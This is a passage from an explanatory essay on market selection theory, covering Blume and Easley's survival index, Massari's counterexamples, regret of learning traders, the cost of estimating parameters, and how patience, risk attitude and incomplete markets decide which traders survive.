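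A symmetric random walk like this one has no trend, but with probability one it reaches every level, however distant, infinitely often. From an equal start, the 0.6 bettor owns over 99% of the money whenever successes outnumber failures by 12 or more. So each bettor in turn comes to own 99% of the money, then at some later time 99.9999%, and loses it again.

The two bettors rarely share the money for long. The typical gap between successes and failures grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so the chance that each bettor owns at least 1% of the money is only about 9% at round 10,000 and about 0.9% at round one million. The price therefore spends nearly all its time close to 0.4 or 0.6 rather than the true probability of 0.5. Under the arcsine law for random walks, there is also about a 41% chance that one of the two bettors leads for more than 90% of a long run. The same law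 implies that the fraction of time each bettor spends near the top does not settle at a positive value here, contrary to what Blume and Easley asserted in their draft of *The Market Organism*.

Whether tied bettors survive depends on the definition of survival. Blume and Easley count a trader as surviving if the trader's share does not tend to zero, so both bettors survive. Easley and colleagues require the share to stay above some positive bound. Neither bettor's share does, so by their definitions neither bettor survives, though neither vanishes.

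At most two different forecasts can tie when there are two outcomes, one on each side of the truth, but any number can tie when there are three or more. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win, and each of three bettors gives a different horse a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Each time a horse wins, its backer's wealth doubles relative to each rival's. A bettor whose horse has won ten more races than either of the other horses is therefore about a thousand times richer than either rival, and each bettor will be in that position infinitely often if the races continue forever.

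Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, prove this for any number of tied traders with different beliefs, as long as all of them discount the future equally. They plot each forecast by the logarithms of its odds, which puts tied forecasts on a curve or surface that bulges outward everywhere. Each forecast therefore has a direction of luck, a pattern of outcomes coming up more or less often than expected, that favours it over all the others at once. Outcomes deviate far from expectation in every such direction infinitely often, and each time the favoured trader owns nearly everything.

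The result changes if the traders differ in patience, which also affects survival in Blume and Easley's model. An impatient trader with an exact forecast can then tie with patient traders whose forecasts are poorer. If the exact forecast lies inside the shape formed by the others, luck in any direction favours some other trader, so the exact forecaster has a sizeable share of wealth only while every outcome has come up about as often as expected. The deviations from the expected counts follow a random walk, which keeps returning to that state when there are two or three outcomes. With four or more, the walk has at least three dimensions and eventually leaves for good. The exact forecaster's share then shrinks to nothing despite the tie on average, and the price may never again come close to the truth.

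### Copying the leader

Massari shows that always copying the richer of two equally accurate rivals leads a bettor to ruin, even without trading costs. The true chance is again 0.5, and the rivals forecast 1/3 and 2/3. The copier adopts the forecast of whichever rival is richer, and forecasts 1/2 when they are equally rich.

The copier loses ground each time the rivals tie. In the next round, the rival that pulls ahead has given the outcome a probability of 2/3, while the copier has given it only 1/2. The copier then bets exactly as the leader does until the next tie. So from one tie to the next, the copier's wealth relative to both rivals falls to (1/2)/(2/3), or three quarters, of its former value. In 10,000 rounds there are about 80 ties on average, and 80 ties would reduce the copier's relative wealth to (3/4)⁸⁰, or about one ten-billionth, of its starting value.

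Comparing the copier with one rival at a time gives the wrong answer. The copier's forecast is never further from the truth than either rival's, and at ties it is exactly right. Its expected log ratio against the 1/3 bettor rises by 0.059 nats per tie. But the copier gets ahead of either rival only during long runs in which the other rival owns almost everything, and a lead over a rival who is poor at the time matters little.

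Massari's own test compares a trader with the whole market. A trader vanishes if and only if the probability the trader gave to the entire record, divided by the probability a Bayesian mixture of all the traders gave to it, tends to zero. For equally patient Kelly bettors this is immediate, because that quotient multiplied by the trader's starting share is the trader's current share. Massari also proves it for other attitudes to risk, in complete markets where total consumption stays within fixed bounds. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari 2013) had already given a counterexample to a 2006 theorem by Blume and Easley on when learning traders vanish. The theorem's condition is based on the sum of each trader's expected accuracy in each round, and applying it to the copier implies that the copier takes over the market.

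### Predictors that learn

A predictor that learns has no fixed distance from the truth, so it has no constant rate of gain or loss. Its regret does the same job. Easley and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight, the single forecast that would have had the lowest total log loss on the outcomes that actually occurred. Write Rᵢ and Rⱼ for two traders' regrets after T rounds. The benchmark is the same for both, so it cancels, and

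ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = Rⱼ − Rᵢ + ln(starting ratio).

This holds exactly after every round, whatever the traders do, and leads directly to the paper's central theorem. A trader survives, meaning its share stays above some positive bound, if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. If the gap to even one rival grows without limit, the trader vanishes.

This standard is stricter than the one computer scientists use when they call a learning method "no-regret", which requires only that regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. For betting problems of this kind, good algorithms guarantee regret of order ln T against any sequence of outcomes. The literature counts that as a success, but it may not be enough in a market. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and have regrets of ln T and 2 ln T. Both average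 regrets tend to zero, yet after a million rounds the first trader has a million times the wealth of the second.

Even a bettor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because a forecast chosen in hindsight can fit chance variation in the record. In the earlier simulation, which had 10 successes in 15 rounds, the hindsight forecast of two thirds beats the true value of 0.5 by 0.85 nats. Easley and colleagues show that over a long run this advantage averages about (S − 1)/2 nats for S possible outcomes, or half a nat for two, and does not grow with time.

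A Bayesian trader with a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, does almost as well as a trader who knows the truth. By the regret bound for mixtures, the Bayesian's log loss is higher by at most ln(1/λ), where λ is the prior weight on the true hypothesis. The Bayesian therefore survives even against a rival who knew the truth from the start.

The length of the list still affects the final division of wealth. Easley and colleagues simulate two Bayesians in a market where the true chance is 0.7. One considers 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other also considers 0.5. Each gives equal weight to every hypothesis on their list. Both survive, and in the long run each has λ times the wealth of a bettor who knew the truth and started with the same amount. Here λ is 1/3 for the shorter list and 1/4 for the longer one, so the trader with the shorter list ends up with four sevenths of the money.

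A trader without such a list has to estimate the probability from the record, and loses more wealth in the process. After t rounds, the observed frequency typically misses the true chance q by about √(q(1 − q)/t). A small forecast error e lowers expected log wealth by about e²/[2q(1 − q)] nats, so the expected loss in round t is about 1/(2t). Over T rounds these losses sum to roughly ½ ln T, which grows without limit even though the estimate converges to q. Against a rival who knows q, the trader's share falls like 1/√T, to about a thousandth after a million rounds. The share still goes to zero, but much more slowly than the exponential decline of a trader who stays wrong.

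*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) derives a matching condition in a different way. A betting strategy survives if the sum of its squared forecast errors is finite, and under mild conditions only if it is. That sum is infinite when the squared errors shrink like 1/t, so under those conditions such a strategy does not survive.

### The cost of each parameter

The half logarithm is the extra log loss from estimating one unknown number. When a Bayesian's hypotheses fill a space of d dimensions, the extra loss is about (d/2) ln T. Clarke and Barron showed this for independent observations, and *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends the upper bound to data whose distribution can change over time and depend on the past.

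Lattimore and Hutter also give an intuitive explanation. T observations determine a parameter to within about 1/√T. Hypotheses closer to the truth than that have predicted about as well as the truth, and those further away have lost most of their weight. In d dimensions, the nearby region has volume about T^(−d/2), so it started with about that fraction of the total weight. In betting terms, the trader initially had only this fraction of the money on nearly correct forecasts. The negative logarithm of this fraction is about (d/2) ln T.

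With the constants included, their bound on the expected extra log loss, compared with knowing the truth, is

ln[1/w(θ)] + (d/2) ln(T/2π) + ½ ln det J(θ),

plus a term that tends to zero. Here w(θ) is the prior density at the true parameter θ, and J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. For a trader who begins with every probability equally likely, when the true chance is 0.5, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 3.23 nats. If exactly 500 of those rounds are successes, the actual cost is also 3.23 nats, and the trader has one twenty-fifth of the wealth of a rival who started level and knew the truth.

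Blume and Easley write in their 2006 paper that the market "selects among Bayesians according to the size of their parameter space". If two traders both have the truth among their hypotheses but one has to estimate more parameters, that trader learns more slowly and vanishes. The difference appears in the running total of losses but not in the average loss per round, because (ln T)/T tends to zero for both traders.

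Suppose one weather forecaster estimates a single chance of rain, while another estimates two, one for days after rain and one for days after dry weather. If the days are independent, both learn the right probability, but estimating the extra parameter reduces the second forecaster's log wealth by about ½ ln T over T days. Over 10,000 days that is 4.6 nats, which leaves the second forecaster with about a hundredth of the first's wealth. But if rain has a probability of 0.6 after a wet day and 0.4 after a dry one, the first forecaster settles on 0.5 and loses about 0.02 nats a day, or about 200 nats in all. Having fewer parameters is an advantage only among forecasters whose hypotheses include the truth. The penalty for allowing dependence can also grow quickly. With ten kinds of weather instead of two, a forecaster who lets each day depend on the day before has 90 parameters to estimate,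 against nine for one who treats the days as independent.

A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities is running a standard no-regret algorithm called exponential weights. Easley and colleagues point out that the two literatures give different guarantees for the same behaviour. Results on Bayesian learning give a regret of (d/2) ln T, while the no-regret bound is d ln T and makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. The regret can be about twice the Bayesian figure. For example, if an event happens in all T rounds, the uniform Bayesian assigns that record a probability of 1/(T + 1) and the best fixed forecast assigns it a probability of 1, so the regret is ln(T + 1).

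Counting parameters can also overstate how much a model loses while learning them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the (d/2) ln T formula for this loss assumes that only one setting of the parameters fits best, and that predictions worsen in every direction away from it. In many models, a whole curve or surface of settings makes identical predictions. A theorem by Sumio Watanabe replaces d/2 in such cases with a smaller number called the learning coefficient. For example, suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, gives rain a probability of 0.5 + ab. If the true chance is 0.5, every setting in which a or b is zero is correct. The learning coefficient is then 1/2, whereas d/2 would be 1. A further correction lowers the loss to about ½ ln T − ln ln T, which is less than that of an ordinary model with one parameter.

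### How long a slightly wrong predictor lasts

A Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses leaves out the truth settles on the closest one, then loses a roughly constant amount per round. Easley and colleagues prove that such a trader's share of wealth shrinks to zero against any no-regret learner, however small the error. But a small error can take a long time to matter, because the Bayesian may settle on a nearly correct forecast while the rival is still learning.

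They estimate how long this lasts by comparing regrets. Let ε be the error of the best hypothesis on the list, measured by total variation distance, which for two outcomes is simply the difference between the two probabilities. Pinsker's inequality puts the relative entropy at 2ε² or more, and it is close to that figure when the true chance is near 0.5. In the most favourable case, then, the slightly wrong trader has an expected regret of 2ε²T + R after T rounds, where R is the regret of someone who knows the truth. If the rival's expected regret is f(T) and the two start level, they typically have equal wealth again at the time τ that solves

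f(τ) = 2ε²τ + R.

After that the slightly wrong trader falls behind for good, apart from fluctuations.

If the rival has a constant regret C, the solution is τ = (C − R)/(2ε²). A rival who knew the truth from the start has C = R and gives no head start. If the rival is a Bayesian with the truth among three equally weighted hypotheses, C − R is ln 3. If the rival's regret is √T, the solution is close to 1/(4ε⁴). If the regret is ln T, the solution has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. The table gives the solutions for two outcomes, with R equal to half a nat.

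| Error ε | Rival is a Bayesian with three hypotheses | Rival's regret is ln T | Rival's regret is √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 rounds | 250 rounds | 2,450 rounds |
| 0.01 | 5,490 rounds | 51,800 rounds | 25 million rounds |
| 0.001 | 549,000 rounds | 7.7 million rounds | 250 billion rounds |

Easley and colleagues give upper bounds of order 1/ε² for a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ for logarithmic regret and 1/ε⁴ for square-root regret. The first and third match the solutions, and the second is valid but loose. The solution for logarithmic regret is of order (1/ε²) ln(1/ε), so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies it by only about 150, while 1/ε³ grows 1,000-fold. A slightly wrong predictor therefore loses to a logarithmic learner considerably sooner than the published bound suggests.

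The equation also gives the accuracy a predictor needs to last a given time. To keep half the wealth for a million rounds against a rival with regret of ln T, its probability can be off by at most about 0.0026. That is demanding for any model of a complicated process, although a market that settles one question a week would take about 19,000 years to complete a million rounds.

The paper tests the idea with a simulation of a million rounds in which the true chance is 0.7. A Bayesian considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, all wrong. The opponent considers 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, and in each round uses the one with the best optimistic estimate of its performance, a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). They start with equal wealth, and during the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian holds half the wealth about half of the time. In the last 500,000 rounds, the UCB learner holds almost all the wealth almost all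 the time.

The Bayesian does better early on than the table would suggest. Its forecast of 0.8 loses 0.028 nats a round, so a rival with regret of ln T would draw level after about 160 rounds. The contest probably lasts longer because the UCB learner loses so much while learning. It bets on one option at a time and has to keep trying the bad ones, and it loses an average of 0.34 nats in each round it spends on 0.3. If it took the lead permanently at around round 5,000, it had by then lost about 140 nats, or some 17 times ln T. A learner that scored all three forecasts after every outcome, as a Bayesian does, would have taken the lead much sooner. In another of the paper's simulations, a Bayesian and a UCB learner consider the same three hypotheses, including the true one, and the Bayesian drives the UCB learner out.

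Errors in updating can be as harmful as errors in the list of hypotheses. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian trader with two hypotheses, one of them true, whose updates are slightly noisy. In each round, a coin toss decides whether the trader gives the new observation slightly too much weight and the old evidence slightly too little, or the reverse. If the noise is 10%, the trader multiplies the accumulated log odds by either 0.9 or 1.1. These factors average to 1, but one of each gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so old evidence typically loses 1% of its weight every two rounds and half of it every 138. As a result, the weight on the true hypothesis keeps fluctuating with recent observations instead of tending to 1. Regret then grows in proportion to time, and any rival that converges to the truth, however slowly, eventually takes over.

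## Blume and Easley's theorems on which traders survive

Every bettor so far has reinvested all their winnings. Investors also spend part of their wealth, so a good forecaster who spends heavily can end up poorer than a bad one who saves.

Suppose trader i saves a fraction dᵢ of their wealth each period and divides the savings among Arrow securities in proportion to their beliefs. If outcome y occurs, their wealth changes by the factor dᵢpᵢ(y)/q(y), where q(y) is now the average of the traders' forecasts weighted by savings. The price cancels out of the ratio between two traders' wealth, and the logarithm of that ratio grows on average by

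ln(dᵢ/dⱼ) + D(true, pⱼ) − D(true, pᵢ)

per period. The second and third terms are the familiar comparison of accuracy. The first has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. To reproduce it, a statistician would have to multiply one hypothesis's weight by dᵢ/dⱼ after every observation, whatever the observation showed.

### Fixed saving rates

In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley described each trader by two rules, one for how much to save and one for how to divide the savings, without asking why the trader follows them. They showed that a rule's survival in the market depends on the expected growth rate of the trader's share of wealth. If one trader's rules give the highest rate in all circumstances, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would if nobody else were trading. A trader achieves the highest rate by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing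 the savings according to the true probabilities, as a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs does.

Correct beliefs alone do not guarantee survival. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. Nearly all the money belongs to a Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 0.6, so the price is about 0.6. A small investor knows the true chance but is much more willing to take risks, and maximizes the expected value of wealth raised to the power 2/3. At that price, the investor puts 85% of their savings on the event and 15% against it. Treated as a forecast, this split has a relative entropy of 0.071 nats from the true probabilities, compared with 0.022 for the Kelly bettor's split of 60% and 40%. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the investor's log wealth falls behind the Kelly bettor's by an average of about 0.050 nats a period.

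The result depends on how wealth is initially divided. If the correct investor owns more than about a quarter of it, their orders push the price far enough toward 0.7 that their stakes become less extreme, and they tend to gain on the mistaken bettor. A wrong belief can also offset the effect of the investor's appetite for risk. An investor with the same appetite who wrongly believes 0.635 would, at a price of 0.6, put 70% on the event, as a correct Kelly bettor does. When saving rates are equal, the market therefore selects traders by their stakes, and by their beliefs only insofar as those lead to good stakes.

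Later work extends the winning rule to ordinary assets, which pay something in many different outcomes. In a survey of this research, Blume and Easley describe a result by Rabah Amir and colleagues on investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth and whose portfolios do not respond to current prices. The winning rule divides wealth among assets according to their expected shares of the total payoff, so an asset expected to provide 30% of all dividends gets 30% of the money.

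### Letting traders choose their saving

The 1992 model fixes saving rates, although an investor who sees very favourable bets has a reason to save more. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that accurate forecasters then prosper most if all traders have the same discount factor. A discount factor is the value a trader puts on utility one period from now relative to utility today, so a trader with a factor of 0.95 is less patient than one with 0.98. Each asset in Sandroni's model yields a random amount of a consumption good every period.

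Letting traders choose how much to save changes the outcome for the bold investor above. Suppose both traders have a discount factor of 0.85. The mistaken Kelly bettor saves 85% of their wealth each period, since a trader with logarithmic utility always saves a fraction equal to the discount factor. The bold investor, who knows that the event is underpriced at 0.6, saves about 95%. The extra saving adds 0.115 nats a period, more than the 0.050 nats lost through excessive stakes, so the bold investor now gains about 0.065 nats a period.

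### The theorem step by step

Sandroni's result covers one kind of economy and assumes that traders are equally patient. In 2006, Blume and Easley dropped both restrictions and showed that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in a complete market. In their survey, they work through the case with the shortest proof, where outcomes are independent draws and no trader's forecast changes.

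A fixed number of traders live forever and share a single consumption good. Trader i has a discount factor βᵢ, a belief pᵢ and a utility function uᵢ, and maximizes the expected discounted sum of utility under pᵢ. Each additional unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. The total supply of the good stays between two positive bounds. Every trader assigns positive probability to everything that can happen.

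The proof does not begin with prices. A competitive equilibrium in a complete market is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division of the good would make one trader better off, by that trader's own beliefs, without making another worse off. Whatever holds for every Pareto-optimal division therefore holds for the market too. Each such division also maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, with weights aᵢ that never change. (A similar weighted sum lies behind Critch's result on agents with different goals.)

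In a market, the weights depend on what the traders own at the start and on its value, which depends on their beliefs. QuantEcon gives an example in which one trader receives a random share of the good each period and the other receives the rest. The first trader expects to receive half, but the second expects the first to receive 5/7. The second trader's higher estimate raises the price of claims on the first trader's income, so the first starts with 10/17 of the wealth. In the Bayesian reading, this fraction is the prior probability of the first trader's model.

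The next step is the first-order condition for the weighted sum. Let h be a particular history of t outcomes, and pᵢ(h) the probability that trader i gave to it. At the optimum, moving a little consumption from one trader to another after h cannot increase the sum, so the quantity

aᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′(cᵢ) = q(h)

has the same value for every trader. Here cᵢ is trader i's consumption after h, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is marginal utility, the value to the trader of slightly more consumption. In market terms, q(h) is the price, paid at the start, of one unit delivered after h. A trader who thought h likely has bought more consumption for that case, and so has a lower marginal utility when it happens.

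Dividing the condition for trader i by the one for trader j removes the price:

uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (aⱼ/aᵢ) · (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ · pⱼ(h)/pᵢ(h).

The ratio of marginal utilities is a constant times a discount ratio and a likelihood ratio. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so the left-hand side is cⱼ/cᵢ. If the traders are also equally patient, the equation is Bayes' rule for the odds between two hypotheses, with consumption in place of probability.

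Now take logarithms and divide by t. The constant disappears as t grows, and by the law of large numbers the average log likelihood ratio tends to the difference between the two relative entropies. The left-hand side, averaged over time, therefore tends to

[ln βⱼ − D(true, pⱼ)] − [ln βᵢ − D(true, pᵢ)].

Blume and Easley call the quantity in each pair of brackets a trader's survival index. If j's index is higher than i's, the ratio of i's marginal utility to j's grows without limit. Trader j's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because j can never consume more than the total available, which is bounded. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, so i's consumption tends to zero.

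So a trader vanishes if its survival index is below the highest in the market. Some traders who tie for the highest index can vanish too.

Blume and Easley also offer an informal explanation for equally patient traders with different fixed beliefs. Over an infinite sequence, two such traders expect different long-run frequencies, so each gives probability zero to practically all the sequences that the other considers possible. Each is willing to trade all their claims on the sequences they consider impossible for more claims on the others. If only one trader has correct beliefs, only that trader holds claims on the sequence that actually occurs. The explanation doesn't cover traders with unequal patience, where one who gave probability zero to the actual sequence can still end up with everything.

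The traders who vanish make every trade willingly. The allocation is Pareto optimal by the traders' own beliefs, so each expects at the start to do well, but a mistaken trader has bought consumption in histories that do not occur. The theorem shows who ends up consuming, but it does not imply that someone who knew the true probabilities would consider the outcome good.

The model relies on strong assumptions. Traders can sign every contract at the start or trade Arrow securities as they go along, but either way they need a market for every history. A trader with fully rational expectations may also need to know how wealth is divided among the others, because prices depend on it. Blume and Easley concede that this last requirement is somewhat implausible.

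### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The utility functions appear only on the left-hand side of the equation for the ratio. The discount factors and beliefs on the right-hand side determine whether the ratio tends to infinity, zero or neither. For any utility function that meets the assumptions, infinite marginal utility means zero consumption, however risk-averse the trader is.

Attitudes to risk still affect how long this takes, as in the earlier example of a cautious trader with a risk-aversion coefficient of 5. For a common family of utility functions, the marginal utility of consumption c is c raised to the power −γ, where γ is that coefficient. When a rival owns nearly everything, a losing trader's log consumption falls at a rate equal to the gap between the two traders' survival indices, divided by γ. Against an equally patient rival with correct beliefs, a trader who believes an event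 has probability 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 typically loses half their consumption about every 32 periods if γ = 1, and about every 160 if γ = 5.

The proof needs the upper bound on total resources. Without it, j could grow ever richer, driving j's marginal utility toward zero, and the ratio could grow without limit even if i's consumption stayed the same or rose. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each trader's marginal utility falls with consumption, and attitudes to risk would matter again. Blume and Easley note that the conclusions still hold if the total grows slowly enough.

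### Patience against accuracy

The survival index measures impatience and error in the same units, so a trader can make up for one with the other. Suppose the true chance of an event is again 0.7. One trader believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Another has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. Their indexes are

ln 0.98 − 0.0216 = −0.0418 and ln 0.95 − 0 = −0.0513.

The first trader gains ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.0311 nats a period from being more patient and loses 0.0216 from the mistaken belief. The net gain over the correct trader is therefore 0.0095 nats a period, and the correct trader vanishes.

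If both traders have logarithmic utility, the correct trader consumes 5% of their wealth each period, while the more patient trader consumes 2%. The correct trader makes better bets throughout, buying claims on the event whenever they cost less than 0.7, but spends the profits instead of reinvesting them. If the two start with equal wealth, the correct trader is still richer after 100 periods in about 30% of cases. On average, the patient trader takes about 730 periods to become a thousand times richer than the correct trader.

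The table shows how impatient a correct trader has to be to lose to mistaken traders with a discount factor of 0.98.

| Mistaken trader's belief (truth 0.7) | Cost of the error, in nats | Correct trader vanishes if their discount factor is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0056 | 0.974 |
| 0.60 | 0.0216 | 0.959 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.903 |
| 0.40 | 0.184 | 0.815 |

The patient trader could hold any belief between about 0.58 and 0.80 and still win against the correct trader, whose discount factor is 0.95.

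Which trader survives also depends on how often they bet, because a discount factor applies to a period of time, while relative entropy measures a loss per bet. If 0.98 and 0.95 are yearly discount factors and the traders bet once a week, the patient trader's advantage is only 0.0006 nats per bet, while the belief of 0.6 still loses 0.0216, so the correct trader now wins easily. To outlast the correct trader, the patient trader would need a belief within about 0.016 of the truth. The more often traders bet, the smaller the error that patience can offset.

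Blume and Easley prove that if total consumption is constant and one trader has a higher index than all the others, Arrow security prices, scaled to sum to one, converge to the beliefs of that trader, the survivor. In the main example, the price of the event settles at the wrong value, 0.6, and stays there, even though another trader knew the true chance from the start. That trader still recognizes the mispricing but has too little wealth to move the price.

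Prices can also move from a correct forecast to a false belief when no trader's beliefs are correct, as happened earlier with the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8. QuantEcon simulates two equally patient traders whose average belief at the start equals the truth. After 100 periods, the trader with the smaller relative entropy (0.073 nats against 0.281) consumes 92% of the total on average.

Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list a correlation between discount factors and beliefs as one reason selection for correct beliefs can fail. If a market contained every combination of patience and belief, some trader would be both correct and as patient as anyone, and so would have the highest index. A false belief can win only if the correct traders are all less patient than some of the mistaken ones. How often that happens depends on real investors and can't be derived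 from the theorem.

### When conditions change

The survival index also applies when the chance of each outcome depends on the previous outcome. Blume and Easley calculate the relative entropy for each preceding outcome, then average the results, weighting each by how often that preceding outcome occurs in the long run.

A trader can therefore survive despite a large error about a rare situation. Suppose a market is calm 95% of the time and in crisis 5% of the time. One trader forecasts perfectly in calm periods but loses 0.2 nats per period in crises, for an overall average loss of 0.010 nats per period. Another forecasts perfectly in crises but loses 0.02 nats per period in calm times, for an average of 0.019. If they are equally patient, the second trader vanishes, even though only that trader forecast crises correctly.

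The same framework covers traders who learn, because the equation for the ratio of marginal utilities uses only the probability each trader gave to the whole record. Blume and Easley point out that any rule for turning past outcomes into the next forecast is equivalent to some fixed belief about entire sequences. Requiring traders to be Bayesian therefore restricts their forecasts only if the observer knows which hypotheses they started with. Blume and Easley find that, other things being equal, the market selects traders who apply Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

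### Massari's correction

A learner's error changes over time, which makes it harder to tell which trader vanishes. The direct method is to follow the ratio between the probabilities that two traders gave to the whole record, but economists have looked for substitutes that are easier to calculate. As Massari explains, Sandroni used each trader's expected error in each round, averaged over time. This gives correct results when one trader falls behind at a steady rate, but the averaging hides any gap that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, such as the extra error from estimating another parameter.

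Theorem 8 of Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, the theorem Massari refuted, instead uses the running total of expected errors, which reflects even gaps that grow slowly.

But the expected total can mislead, because the log ratio between two traders' probabilities is the expected total plus luck, and the effect of luck typically grows like the square root of the number of rounds. An expected advantage that grows in proportion to the number of rounds eventually outweighs luck, but one that grows more slowly may not. For example, a bettor who copies the richer of two equally accurate rivals has an expected advantage of about 4.7 nats over either rival after 10,000 rounds. Luck moves the log ratio by around 50 nats either way over the same period, so the expected total is almost no help in predicting who is ahead.

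The mistake does not affect the survival index. In a later appendix, Massari explains that Theorem 8 can give a wrong answer only when the log ratio grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A difference in survival index makes the log ratio grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Comparing a trader with the whole market

The earlier test that compares a trader with the whole market also follows from the first-order condition. Massari keeps the price in the condition and rearranges it as

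aᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) / q(h) = 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

Adding this up over all the traders gives

Σ aᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h) / q(h) = Σ 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

The right-hand side is bounded above because nobody consumes more than the total available, and it is bounded below by a positive number because at least one trader always consumes at least an equal share. The left-hand side therefore has the same bounds, so the price of a history always stays within a fixed factor of a weighted sum of the traders' beliefs, discounted for each trader's patience.

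If all traders are equally patient, this sum is the probability that a Bayesian mixture would give to the history, apart from the common discount and a constant. So the link between markets and Bayes' rule also holds, more loosely, for traders who are not Kelly bettors. Suppose two equally patient traders both have γ = 5 and begin with equal consumption, and total consumption stays constant. In any single round, the price may differ noticeably from the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts. But after correcting for the discount, the price of an entire history is always between 1/16 and 1 times the mixture's probability for it. The logarithms therefore differ by at most ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, however long the history is.

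The test follows immediately, in a form that also allows for differences in patience. A trader vanishes if and only if

βᵢᵗpᵢ(h) / Σ βⱼᵗpⱼ(h)

tends to zero, where the sum in the denominator includes every trader in the market. Massari shows that the largest term in that sum can replace the whole of it. What matters is therefore whether a trader keeps falling further behind whoever is in front at the time, even if no single rival pulls away for good.

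Massari also studies a trader, the follower, who uses market prices as a forecast. All traders have the same discount factor and the same γ, total consumption is constant, and the lead among the other traders keeps changing forever. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the follower keeps a constant share of consumption. The follower ends up with all consumption if γ is above 1 and vanishes if γ is below 1.

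The differences come from saving. The other traders disagree with the prices, so each of them expects to profit from betting. Traders with γ above 1 respond by consuming more now, while those with γ below 1 save more to take advantage of the expected profits. The follower expects no such profit, so it does neither. Suppose γ is 2 and two equally rich traders forecast 1/3 and 2/3. A follower with a small share of the market then increases that share by about 1.5% in one round. The gain shrinks almost to nothing while one of the two owns nearly everything, and returns whenever they are equally rich again. Even a follower who owns almost the whole market does not independently influence the market's forecast, because the relative prices of the outcomes still depend entirely on the other traders' beliefs.

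## Markets in which the accurate trader loses

Impatience can ruin an accurate trader even in a complete market. The survival theorems also assume that traders can bet on every outcome and that total consumption stays within fixed bounds. If either assumption fails, an accurate trader can lose to an equally patient rival with inaccurate beliefs.

### When nobody can bet on the error

Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, which two traders buy from a third. The asset doubles a buyer's money every period. One buyer, the realist, knows this. The other, the optimist, is certain each time that the money will triple, and never learns from being wrong. The two buyers are equally patient, have a risk-aversion coefficient γ of 1/2, and live off their initial wealth.

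A trader of this kind who expects money to grow by a factor R saves the fraction

β^(1/γ) · R^((1 − γ)/γ)

of their wealth. With the discount factor in the example, β = 1/√8, this comes to R/8. The realist therefore saves a quarter of their wealth and the optimist three eighths. Both then get back twice what they saved, so the realist's wealth halves each period while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. If they are level at date 1, the realist's share of their combined wealth at date t is

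1 / (1 + (3/2)^(t−1)).

The share drops to 12% by date 6 and to 1.7% by date 11. (The payoffs and prices printed in the paper do not quite give returns of 2 and 3, but the published share follows from those returns.)

The optimist's wealth also shrinks here, but more slowly than the realist's. The optimist's error costs them nothing relative to the realist, because the realist cannot bet against it. The realist can only buy more or less of the asset, and neither choice pays off specifically when the optimist is wrong.

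An Arrow security that pays only when the asset doubles would let the traders place the missing bet. Each trader must have some doubt, because if both were certain, they would want to bet without limit and no price could balance their orders. Suppose the realist gives doubling a probability of 0.99 and the optimist gives it 0.01. By the first-order condition for complete markets, each doubling then multiplies the realist's consumption relative to the optimist's by (0.99/0.01)^(1/γ), which is 99², or about 9,800, when γ = 1/2. The optimist's share of consumption therefore becomes negligible almost at once.

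Optimism helps in the one-asset market only because γ is below 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), traders save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect, so the relative wealth of the optimist and the realist would stay constant. With γ = 2, the optimist would feel rich, save less than the realist and lose about 18% of their relative wealth each period.

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) shows that pessimism can be an advantage when markets are incomplete. In its example, two people share a constant total income. Each period, one person gets a third of it and the other gets two thirds, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. One person knows the odds, while the other believes that their own chance of the low income is 0.55. Both have relative risk aversion γ = 2. If they can trade Arrow securities, the pessimist bets too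 heavily on their own bad luck, and their average consumption falls from 0.49 to 0.43 over 100 periods. If they can only borrow and lend at a risk-free rate, the pessimist's average consumption rises from 0.49 to 0.53, because they save for misfortunes that come less often than they expect.

Blume and Easley also cite Beker and Chattopadhyay's work on markets with only money and one risky asset. In such markets, some trader is commonly driven out, but traders' beliefs do not determine which one.

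### Economies that keep growing

Attitudes to risk matter again once total consumption has no upper limit. Blume and Easley work out how much they matter when the total grows at a steady rate, with its logarithm rising by g each period. If trader i has a constant risk-aversion coefficient γᵢ, the survival index becomes

ln βᵢ − D(true, pᵢ) + (1 − γᵢ)g.

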